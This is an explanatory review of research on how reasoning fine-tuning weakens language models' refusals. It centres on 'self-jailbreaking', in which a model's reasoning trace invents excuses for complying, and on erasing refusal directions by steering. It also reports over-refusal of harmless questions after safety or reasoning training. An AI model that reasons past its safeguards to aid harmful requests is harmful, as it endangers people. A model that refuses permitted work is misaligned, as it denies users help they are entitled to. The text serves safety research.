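# How fine-tuning for reasoning weakens a model's refusals, step by step

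## Reasoning models, fine-tuning and refusal

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Many developers build one by taking a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and training it further on worked solutions in mathematics, science or programming. This training, known as reasoning fine-tuning, makes the model better at solving problems but often weakens its refusals, even though the new data contain nothing harmful.

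In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied s1.1-7B, a version of Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 problems, mostly in science and mathematics. They asked it how to create a website promoting white supremacy. In its reasoning trace (the text before the final answer), the model first noted that promoting hate is illegal in many places. A few sentences later, it wrote that the user may be "just curious" or working on a story. Its final answer called such a site illegal and unethical, then gave steps for building one. The original Qwen model complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests in the same test set, while s1.1-7B complied with most of them. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 training examples for phrases that recur in such excuses and found none of the common ones.

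### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reasoning model works in the same way, but it has learned to produce a trace between special markers and then a final answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, write the probability of the whole output as a product:

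P(trace, answer | prompt) = P(trace | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, trace)

The first factor is a product with one term for each token of the trace, and each term depends on the prompt and every earlier token. An early sentence therefore becomes input to every later one. The model cannot delete a sentence it has written, so it can only contradict it in a later one.

Small differences can grow as a model generates text. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), who made the 1,000-problem training set, ran their model several times with the same random seed and always took the most probable token. Tiny numerical differences in the computation still occurred. Some pairs of outputs matched for thousands of tokens, then differed in one token and ended in entirely different answers.

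The formula also separates two ways training can raise compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a model's traces on a harmful request contain an excuse, and that the model complies after 90% of those traces and after 10% of the others. Its overall compliance rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. If training doubles the share of traces with an excuse to 60%, compliance rises to 58%. If training instead leaves the traces unchanged but raises compliance after traces without an excuse from 10% to 44%, overall compliance again rises to about 58%. Someone who sees only the final answers cannot tell the two changes apart.

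### Training for reasoning and training for refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a target response, and training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the sum of −log P(response | prompt) over the examples. This makes each token of the target more probable given the tokens before it. With reasoning data, the target is a reasoning trace followed by an answer. No term in the sum rewards or penalises refusal, so the training objective does nothing to preserve it.

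Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model. Muennighoff and colleagues selected their 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and diversity. They took the traces first from a Google Gemini model and then, for s1.1, from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their automatic grader marked only 63% of the s1.1 solutions as correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Training the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that so little data is enough because the model's original training already included a great deal of reasoning, which fine-tuning only activates. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples of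 R1's outputs to train the R1-Distill models, a family of smaller Qwen and Llama models.

Reinforcement learning needs no written solutions. The model produces its own attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the case where a program checks each answer and pays a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large application of the idea. For each question the model writes 16 outputs, and each output i receives an advantage

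Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct output then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct outputs, including the reasoning trace, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. The model also gets a reward for putting its reasoning between the markers, but in this first form of the training, no reward depends on what the reasoning contains.

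Developers teach refusal with much the same methods. They fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or train it to prefer the better of two responses to the same request. In reinforcement learning, a second model trained on labelled examples can score how safe each response is. DeepSeek trained such a model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to score the reasoning trace as well as the answer. DeepSeek used general-purpose data, with rewards for helpfulness and safety, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. The distilled models learned from R1's outputs but did not go through that stage.

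Safety examples can be a small part of a large training mix. The recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 2.1 million supervised examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 10,957 of them as coming from CoCoNot, a dataset on when to decline a request.

### Starting models and pretrained models

A pretrained model has learned to predict text and has had no instruction or safety training. The starting model is the safety-trained model that a given fine-tuning run begins with; for s1.1-7B, it is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Many papers use "base model" for either one. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses "base" for pretrained models, while Yong and Bach use it for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Muennighoff and colleagues call the same model "pretrained" in one place and "our base model" in another.

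*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often different versions of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The rate was 39.0% for the pretrained model, 3.9% for the finished chat model and 7.6% for the finished reasoning model. The reasoning model therefore looks much safer than the pretrained model but less safe than the chat model. The two finished models come from separate branches with different data and objectives, so the gap between them can't be attributed to reasoning training alone.

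The R1-Distill models raise a related difficulty. Yang and colleagues compare the 7-billion-parameter version with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but note that DeepSeek trained it from a mathematics model of the same family. The comparison shows that the two models differ in refusal, but it shows that training weakened refusal only if the mathematics model refused in the first place.

### Measuring refusal

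The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged harmful. Despite the name, it applies to plain requests as well as disguised ones. Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing a harmless request. XSTest, the usual test for over-refusal, contains harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

The attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmless requests both matter, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Nguyen and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse in three ways on closely related data. They then tested it on plain and disguised requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and on XSTest.

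| Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised, plain refusals | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Supervised, with safety reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Preference-based | 1.2% | 34.4% |

Every method made the model safer on harmful requests but also made it refuse at least a third of the harmless ones. Safety training does not have to cause this much over-refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, with safety reasoning, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time and the model refused only 0.8% of harmless requests.

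Papers differ in what they count as harmful. Yong and Bach had another language model grade each final answer from 1 to 5, ignoring the reasoning trace, and counted any score of 2 or more as harmful. A score of 2 includes mostly unhelpful replies with one useful detail. Other researchers search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which counts incoherent replies as compliance. *Olmo 3* (2025) inverts the attack success rate and reports it as "refusal accuracy", so higher is better.

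### Reading refusal inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Some properties of the text correspond roughly to a direction, a vector along which activations shift when the property is present.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at every layer and at several token positions just before the reply, and kept the resulting vector that best controlled refusal on other instructions.

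Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same in two. If the harmful average is (5, 1) and the harmless average is (2, −3), their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). An activation's projection onto this direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (4, 2) the projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, close to the harmful average's 3.8. For (1, −1) it is −0.2, nearer to the harmless average's −1.2. A researcher can compute the projection at each token to see how it rises or falls through a trace.

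Steering changes the activation while the model runs. Adding three times the direction to (1, −1) gives (2.8, 1.4) and raises the projection from −0.2 to 2.8. Subtracting four times the direction from (4, 2) gives (1.6, −1.2), whose projection is zero. When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction in this way at every layer and token, the models stopped refusing many harmful instructions. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and one would not list the health benefits of yoga.

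The word "single" in their title may overstate the result. After they removed the direction from Llama-2 7B, the attack success rate on the HarmBench test was 79.9% without the model's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but only 22.6% with it. The method also contrasts harmful with harmless prompts, so the resulting vector may combine recognition of harm with refusal. Yong and Bach extracted separate directions for compliance and perceived harm and found them nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still be likely to answer it.

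A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from an activation. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and turns it into a probability, with weights fitted on labelled examples. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that probes detect harmfulness far more clearly at the markers that open the assistant's turn, which the researchers inserted partway through a reply, than at the reply's own tokens. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but steering is a more direct test of whether the model uses it.

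### Earlier findings on ordinary chat models

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in chat models before reasoning models existed. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction-following data and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. They counted only answers with the worst score on a five-point scale, a stricter standard than Yong and Bach's, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. In further runs on Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness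 may conflict with it.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a more specific weakness, that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the paper compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers, their predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Forcing the pretrained Llama-2 to begin with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When the safety-trained model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

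Qi and colleagues' explanation is that people who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then stop, so the model never practises recovering from one. When the researchers added such examples, the 42.1% fell to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 almost three times as strongly as the standard version. Shallow safety training is thus a result of common methods, and other methods work further into a response.

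In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning on GSM8k, a set of school-level math word problems with short solutions, raised Llama-2's attack success rate only from 1.5% to 3.3%, whereas fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised it to 23.4%. The models and tests differ from those used for s1.1, but the result makes it unlikely that mathematical content alone removes refusals. Unlike GSM8k, the s1.1 data include a long trace before each answer. The older safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of the output. In a model trained on data like s1.1, those tokens belong to the trace, and the final answer may begin thousands of tokens later.

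## How much refusal is lost, and why tests of the starting model miss it

### Attack rates before and after

Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models and a non-reasoning counterpart of each on the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject. The requests are undisguised and cover subjects such as hate, non-violent crime and illegal goods. The counterparts all had attack success rates below 5%, while the reasoning models' rates ranged from 60% to 95%. The rate for s1.1-7B was 80.2%. The nine models have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters and belong to the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Some went through supervised fine-tuning, some through reinforcement learning, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning through both.

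Researchers noticed the problem soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Yong and Bach cite several papers from that year that found reasoning models less safe than the models they came from, unless the developers had added safety training. They also cite Zhou and colleagues' early assessment of R1, which found that models with stronger reasoning can do more harm when they answer an unsafe question. Few of these early papers examined why the refusals had weakened.

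### Which comparisons are true before-and-after pairs

A drop in refusal can be attributed to fine-tuning only if the "before" model is the one that was fine-tuned. Only the pairs for the three s1.1 models clearly meet this condition. The other pairs don't meet it or can't be checked from the documentation.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists the starting model for each of the six distilled models. Five began as pretrained models. The sixth, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which Yong and Bach did not test, began as a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting model for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. Yang and colleagues name the chat version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but DeepSeek trained the model, so its record is more reliable.

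| Reasoning model tested by Yong and Bach | Weights it started from | True before-and-after pair? |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Yes |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pretrained | No |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | No |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | Phi-4-mini, version not given | Unclear |
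| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3, version not given | Unclear |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Qwen3, version not given | Unclear |

The mismatch matters a good deal for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The model Yong and Bach compared it with complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, so that model was probably the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek started from the pretrained version, for which Nguyen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 65.5% on a mixture of plain and disguised StrongReject requests. Yang and colleagues measured 37.3% for the distilled model on StrongReject. These figures make it doubtful that the distilled model ever had strong refusals to lose, although they do not prove that distillation made it safer, because the requests and judges differ.

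The evidence that reinforcement learning alone removes refusals is thin for a similar reason. Yong and Bach describe only two models in the set as trained that way: Nemotron, from the chip company Nvidia, and UniReason. They compared Nemotron with Qwen2.5-Instruct, although they note that Nvidia started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already gave unsafe answers to 58.2% of the requests in SORRY-Bench. Much of Nemotron's compliance may therefore predate Nvidia's training. UniReason started from an unspecified version of Qwen3.

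Two further pairs, outside Yong and Bach's set, point to losses of very different sizes. Yang and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained to refuse, and fine-tuned it on SafeChain, a set of reasoning traces intended to make models safer. The attack success rate against the model on StrongReject rose from 5.8% to 38.3%, with the same judge scoring both versions. This suggests that harmless-looking traces can weaken refusals even when chosen with safety in mind.

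The second pair shows a much smaller change than the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1 produced. VibeThinker-3B is a reasoning model from the Chinese company Weibo, and Latif and colleagues give its starting point as the chat model Qwen2.5-3B. They sampled eight responses from each model to each of 200 harmful requests. Qwen2.5-3B gave unsafe final answers 12.3% of the time, and VibeThinker-3B did so 16.6% of the time. The 60–95% range comes from a particular group of models under a particular test, so we shouldn't expect it from every reasoning model.

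In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, a wider audit that also covered behaviour other than refusal, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with matched chat models across supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. They scored only the final answers. In their headline comparison, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, while the safety score (100% minus the attack success rate) fell from 80% to 20%. The safety figures compare chat models with distilled ones on adversarial prompts, so they can't be compared directly with the StrongReject results. If the distilled models include DeepSeek's smaller ones, their starting weights also differ from those of the chat models.

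The audit also found a case where refusals increased. Kini and colleagues asked models to judge whether an action in a short scenario was wrong. The chat models refused 0.5% of these questions, and the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces refused 82.7%. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 25.7%. These are not the same models as in the 80%-to-20% comparison, but the result shows that reasoning fine-tuning can also make a model refuse questions it used to answer.

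### Why studies report different rates

Published rates for a single model can differ by a factor of ten. One example is Qwen3-8B, which Yang and colleagues and Latif and colleagues both tested on undisguised requests.

| Requests | Judge | Responses judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | Llama Guard 3 | 5.8% |
| AILuminate | Llama Guard 2 | 9.1% |
| AILuminate and SORRY-Bench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0% |
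| SORRY-Bench | SORRY-Bench's own judge | 58.6% |

AILuminate is a public set of 1,200 harmful prompts. Llama Guard is a family of classifiers that label a response safe or unsafe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Latif and colleagues compressed the model's weights to four bits each to save memory, which may explain some of the difference between the first row and the rest. The choice of requests also affects the results.

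The choice of judge can make a large difference even when the requests are the same. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues found that Claude Haiku classified 14.5% of VibeThinker-3B's responses as unsafe, while the benchmark's own judge classified 38.5% as fulfilling the request. The rates differ partly because a response can do what was asked without containing much that is dangerous. Switching from Haiku to the benchmark's judge also raised the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 3.4% to 17.0%. The order of the models changed as well. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct looked less safe than GPT-5.5 and two Claude models according to Haiku, but safer than all three according to SORRY-Bench's judge.

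General-purpose models also disagree with one another when they act as judges. On a shared set of responses, Claude Haiku marked about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. Haiku and Opus agreed on 87% of the responses, but that figure is flattering, because two judges who call most responses safe will often agree by chance. If they labelled responses independently at these rates, they would agree on 0.23 × 0.11 + 0.77 × 0.89 = 71% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

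κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the judges' agreement is (0.87 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Latif and colleagues report 0.56. Each judge was much more consistent with itself on repeated readings, scoring 0.89 to 0.96, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as unsafe. In 134 of 246 disputed cases, only Haiku called the response unsafe, often because the response discussed a harmful subject at length or was short and ambiguous.

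Differences in strictness would matter little if every judge ranked the models in the same order. The judges' rankings of the Olmo 3 versions correlated at 0.95 to 0.98, but the order can still change among the worst models. Of three versions that Latif and colleagues list separately, each judge rated a different one most unsafe. The pretrained version scored 50% with Haiku, 33% with GPT and 28% with Opus.

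All this helps explain why the figures for DeepSeek's distilled models vary. On StrongReject, Yang and colleagues found rates of 37.3% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 49.2% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Yong and Bach found at least 60% for both, with GPT-5 as the judge. Part of the gap probably comes from Llama Guard. Its previous version gave a lower rate than Haiku for every model that Latif and colleagues scored with both on AILuminate. For VibeThinker-1.5B, the rates were 26.9% with Llama Guard and 54.5% with Haiku.

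Yong and Bach's low threshold of 2 out of 5 may matter less than it seems. They examined by hand 102 responses from s1.1-7B whose traces contained excuses, and about 90% of the answers scored 3, meaning an accurate outline with some specific details. These would still count at a threshold of 3, but most would not at 4, so the rate would be far lower for a reader who cares only about complete, usable instructions.

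The two studies also differ in trace length. Yong and Bach fixed it at 500 tokens, which is short for models that may write thousands. A short limit could raise compliance by ending the trace before the model reconsiders, or lower it by leaving the model less room to justify complying. Because the studies differ in both the judge and the reasoning settings, comparing them can't separate these effects.

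Some responses have no final answer. When Latif and colleagues had VibeThinker-3B always pick the most probable token, 435 of its 1,200 responses on AILuminate never got past the trace, and most of these were stuck repeating themselves. Of the 765 answers it did give, 140 (18.3%) were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, though the model had not refused those requests. When the researchers instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the model finished 97% of its responses on a different set of harmful requests.

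### Answers, traces and whole outputs

Most of the rates so far cover only the final answer. Users of an open-weight model can usually read the trace too, so harmful instructions in the trace are as available to them as those in the answer. Latif and colleagues therefore define three unsafe rates, all based on a judge that scores a text 1 if it provides real help with the harmful request and 0 if it doesn't.

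- The **answer-only rate** is the share of final answers labelled 1. It leaves out responses that have no answer.
- For the **trace-or-answer rate**, the judge reads the trace and the answer separately. A response counts as unsafe if either gets a 1, so its label is max(trace label, answer label), with a missing answer counted as 0.
- For the **whole-output rate**, the judge reads the trace and answer together and gives them a single label.

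Suppose a model responds to ten harmful requests as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Number of responses | Trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Harmless | Refuses |
| 2 | Harmful | Harmful |
| 1 | Harmful | Refuses |
| 1 | Harmful | Missing |

Two of the model's nine answers were harmful, so the answer-only rate is 2/9, or 22%. In the third row, the model works out the harmful instructions in its trace but then declines to give them, which an answer-only test counts as a success. The trace-or-answer rate counts both this response and the unfinished one as harmful, so it is 4/10, or 40%. The whole-output rate is also 40% if the judge catches all four, but only 30% if the polite refusal at the end leads it to pass the third row.

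A model's answers can be unsafe more often than its reasoning traces. Claude Haiku labelled 43.2% of Qwen3-0.6B's traces and 52.8% of its answers unsafe. There were 849 unsafe answers but only about 707 unsafe traces, so at least about 140 unsafe answers followed a trace that Haiku had judged safe. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 70. A filter that checked only the traces would have missed these answers, even if it matched Haiku's judgement perfectly.

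Judges can also overlook harm in a long output. The whole output includes the final answer, so a consistent judge that calls the answer unsafe would also call the whole output unsafe. In the test of VibeThinker-3B with eight responses per request, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 262 answers unsafe when it read them alone. For 41 of these, about one in six, it labelled the whole output safe when it read the trace first and then the answer. It labelled 247 whole outputs unsafe. Of these, 221 (262 − 41) also had an unsafe answer, and the other 26 were harmful only in the trace, or only when the judge read both parts together. The 41 misses explain how the whole-output rate for this model, 15.4%, could be lower than the answer-only rate of 16.6%.

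Latif and colleagues also shortened long texts before judging them, keeping only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters. At around four characters per token, a trace of 2,000 tokens already exceeds this limit. Any harmful instructions in the removed middle would not count towards the trace rate. This problem affects reasoning models far more than chat models with short replies.

Yong and Bach labeled nearly 8,300 sentences in 250 traces by hand, looking for excuses the model generated for complying, and then gave GPT-5 the same task to compare its labels with theirs. Of the traces that GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% contained such an excuse, and it found 93.0% of the traces that did. This is a good result, but the traces averaged only about 33 sentences, and excuses are easier to define than harmful assistance. Latif and colleagues had no comparable check of their judges against human labels.

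### What a test of the starting model leaves out

The most obvious reason tests of the starting model miss the loss is that fine-tuning changes the weights. A safety test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doesn't cover s1.1-7B, which is fine-tuned from it, and s1.1-7B's 80.2% attack success rate on StrongReject shows how little of the earlier result may carry over. Kini and colleagues checked the technical reports for several models and found a safety evaluation in the Qwen2.5 report but none in the s1 report. In this case, the developers' reports covered safety only before the reasoning training.

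A test of a chat model also doesn't show what the model will do after a long reasoning trace. Researchers can study the effect of the trace separately in Qwen3, because users can turn its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, using AILuminate and SORRY-Bench.

| Model | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
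|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Turning on reasoning made every model slightly less safe, although for the largest the difference could be chance (p = 0.0535). The trace-or-answer rate rose more, by 5 to 13 percentage points, partly because with reasoning off there is no trace to judge. These increases are much smaller than the losses in the s1.1 models. However, Alibaba had trained Qwen3 to work in both modes, and a model whose safety training never included a trace may be affected more by writing one.

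The remaining gap is in the kind of test used. A developer might ask a model to sort requests into safe and unsafe ones, assuming that a model that can tell them apart will refuse the unsafe ones. Yong and Bach tried this with their fine-tuned models by following each StrongReject request with a question about whether the request was safe or unsafe. The models answered "unsafe" for 95–99% of the requests, but they complied with most of the same requests when the question was left out. The plotted results cover s1.1, R1-Distill-Llama and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, as well as their non-reasoning counterparts.

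Every request in StrongReject is harmful, so a model that labeled every request unsafe would score 100% on the classification test. The test would need harmless requests as well to show that the models can distinguish the two. The added question also prompts the model to consider harm, which an ordinary request does not. Even so, the result shows that such a test is no substitute for measuring refusal, because all three reasoning models would have passed it before or after fine-tuning.

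Tests of online services pose a different problem, because a service may include filters that are not part of the model's weights. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a filter that checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which compares the response with a set of safety rules. The service can then withdraw the response. DeepSeek reports that this filter makes its service considerably safer, especially against jailbreaks. Someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them gets none of this protection.

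The same difficulty affects the low rates for commercial models. When Latif and colleagues sent the 1,200 AILuminate prompts to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's systems blocked 96, and another 115 returned empty responses. The researchers counted all 211 as safe. Among the responses that a judge read, 3.0% were unsafe, compared with 2.5% overall. The difference is small, but the blocked prompts are presumably among the more dangerous ones, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how the model would have answered them.

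DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence does not require a safety test after fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* recommends that developers who offer the model as a service add a filter like DeepSeek's own, but this recommendation does not address developers who publish new weights. Yong and Bach advise that second group, urging developers of open reasoning models to include safety examples in the reasoning training itself, since the starting model's refusals may not survive it.

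## The view that the model argues itself out of refusing

The s1.1 models can label a harmful request as unsafe and then answer it. Yong and Bach attribute this to the model's reasoning, which first identifies the harm and then gives a reason why helping would be acceptable. The final answer follows from that reason. On this account, the model can still recognize harmful requests, whereas researchers had often explained lost refusals in chat models as forgetting.

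Each sentence of a reasoning trace influences the later ones, so an excuse in the trace may work much like an excuse in the user's message. To test this, Yong and Bach added excuse sentences written by s1.1-7B to StrongReject requests and sent them to ordinary chat models. The excuses led the model s1.1-7B was fine-tuned from, as well as models from other families, to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. An excuse in the prompt can therefore change a model's answer, though a model may treat its own reasoning differently.

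The account also fits a result from Jiang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models became much safer when forced to skip the trace. Yong and Bach argue that without a trace, the model cannot write out a justification for answering. The effect was smaller in Qwen3, where turning off reasoning lowered the rate of unsafe answers by at most 9 percentage points.

### What counts as self-jailbreaking

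Yong and Bach define self-jailbreaking as a model reasoning its way past its safety training to help with a harmful request, when the user has made no attempt to deceive or jailbreak it. For example, a model self-jailbreaks if the user gives no reason for the request and the model assumes the user is writing a novel, whereas accepting a user's claim to be writing one is an ordinary jailbreak.

The excuses take four recurring forms. Often the model assumes good intent. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, s1.1-7B suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. In other traces, the model assumes that the request is hypothetical or part of a story. It may also claim that answering would have a benefit. When asked for content that incites religious hatred, s1.1-7B imagined a friend who wanted such content, and reasoned that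 working out what it might look like could help steer the friend away from it. Finally, the model may claim a legal exception. The 14-billion-parameter s1.1 noted that a phone scam could be a felony, then suggested that the user might live in a country with different laws.

To count the excuses, Yong and Bach sorted 100 traces from five models by hand, with separate categories for educational purposes and fiction. Good intent, hypothetical situations and supposed benefits were among the most common excuses, but the mix varied by model. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling harmful behaviour in traces, classes assumed good intent as "Intent Rationalization", separately from excuses that redescribe the task as harmless.

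### How often models write excuses

To find excuses at scale, Yong and Bach split each trace into numbered sentences and asked GPT-5 to list the numbers of those that were excuses. They told it to be selective and to leave out sentences that only proposed solutions. On the 250 traces that they had labelled by hand, GPT-5 was right about 93% of the time in both senses, counting either the traces it flagged or the traces it should have flagged. Picking out the exact sentences was harder. For that task they report an F1 score of 89.7%, where

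F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really are excuses, and recall is the share of real excuses that GPT-5 flagged.

Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of successful attacks had at least one excuse in the trace. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the instructions to GPT-5 defined an excuse as something a model writes when it "clearly understands that the request is harmful". A judge that followed this definition strictly would have flagged only traces that showed such understanding. The figure also excludes traces without an excuse, so it doesn't measure how often the models recognised harm overall.

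The excuses do not seem to be copied from the training data. Yong and Bach did not find common phrases such as "maybe the user", "fiction", "hypothetical", "education" and "curious" in s1.1's training examples. But a phrase search can't rule out that the data taught a broader habit. Worked solutions often include several readings of a problem, and a model that learned to compare readings of physics questions might do the same with a request that it would previously have refused immediately. This is only a guess, and testing it would require tracing the excuses back to particular training examples. Yong and Bach suggest studying the training data's role with influence functions, which estimate how much each example contributed to an output.

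### Compliance and perceived harm inside the model

If an excuse changes how the model treats a request, the change should show up in the model's activations. Yong and Bach looked for it using two activation directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. They built both from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which s1.1-7B was fine-tuned from, because it follows system prompts more reliably than s1.1-7B.

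For the compliance direction, the researchers wrote pairs of opposed system prompts, one telling the model always to help and the other always to decline. Under each prompt, the model answered 100 questions from XSTest. They kept the responses that obeyed the system prompt. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and subtracted the average for declining from the average for helping. For perceived harm, the model had to classify each question as safe or unsafe, and the system prompts told it which answer to give.

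The projection score of a sentence at layer l is

score = (hₗ · vₗ) / ‖V‖

hₗ is the activation at layer l for the last token of the sentence, vₗ is the direction at that layer, and ‖V‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating the directions from all layers. Suppose a model has two layers, with directions (3, 4) and (0, 12). The concatenated vector (3, 4, 0, 12) has length 13, so an activation of (2, 1) at the first layer scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 13 ≈ 0.77. Because the divisor is the same at every layer, the layers with the longest directions, where the two kinds of response differed most, have the most influence on the average.

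A direction built in this way might only track which word the system prompt told the model to say. But another test by Yong and Bach suggests that the two directions have separate effects. They asked the model to classify a harmful request rather than answer it. Steering against compliance made the model decline to classify the request, while steering against perceived harm made it classify the request as safe.

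s1.1-7B already differs from its starting model, Qwen, before either has written anything. At the last token of the same harmful prompts, s1.1-7B scored far higher on compliance than Qwen, with the gap opening in the later layers. Yong and Bach propose that reasoning training makes the model more compliant in general, and that the model therefore writes excuses that play down the harm. So even in their account, the excuse is a middle step in a process that starts with a change in the weights.

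They then followed both scores through the 26 sentences of s1.1-7B's trace on the white supremacist website, numbered from 0. Sentence 5 contains the legal warning. Later sentences suggest excuses for the request: a mock site for educational purposes (sentence 6), a curious user or a story (sentence 9), and a student researching extremism (sentence 15). Reminders to be careful appear between them. The compliance score tends to rise at the excuses, and the perceived harm score tends to fall. By sentence 20, the trace is outlining an answer that gives general information while stressing that such a site is illegal.

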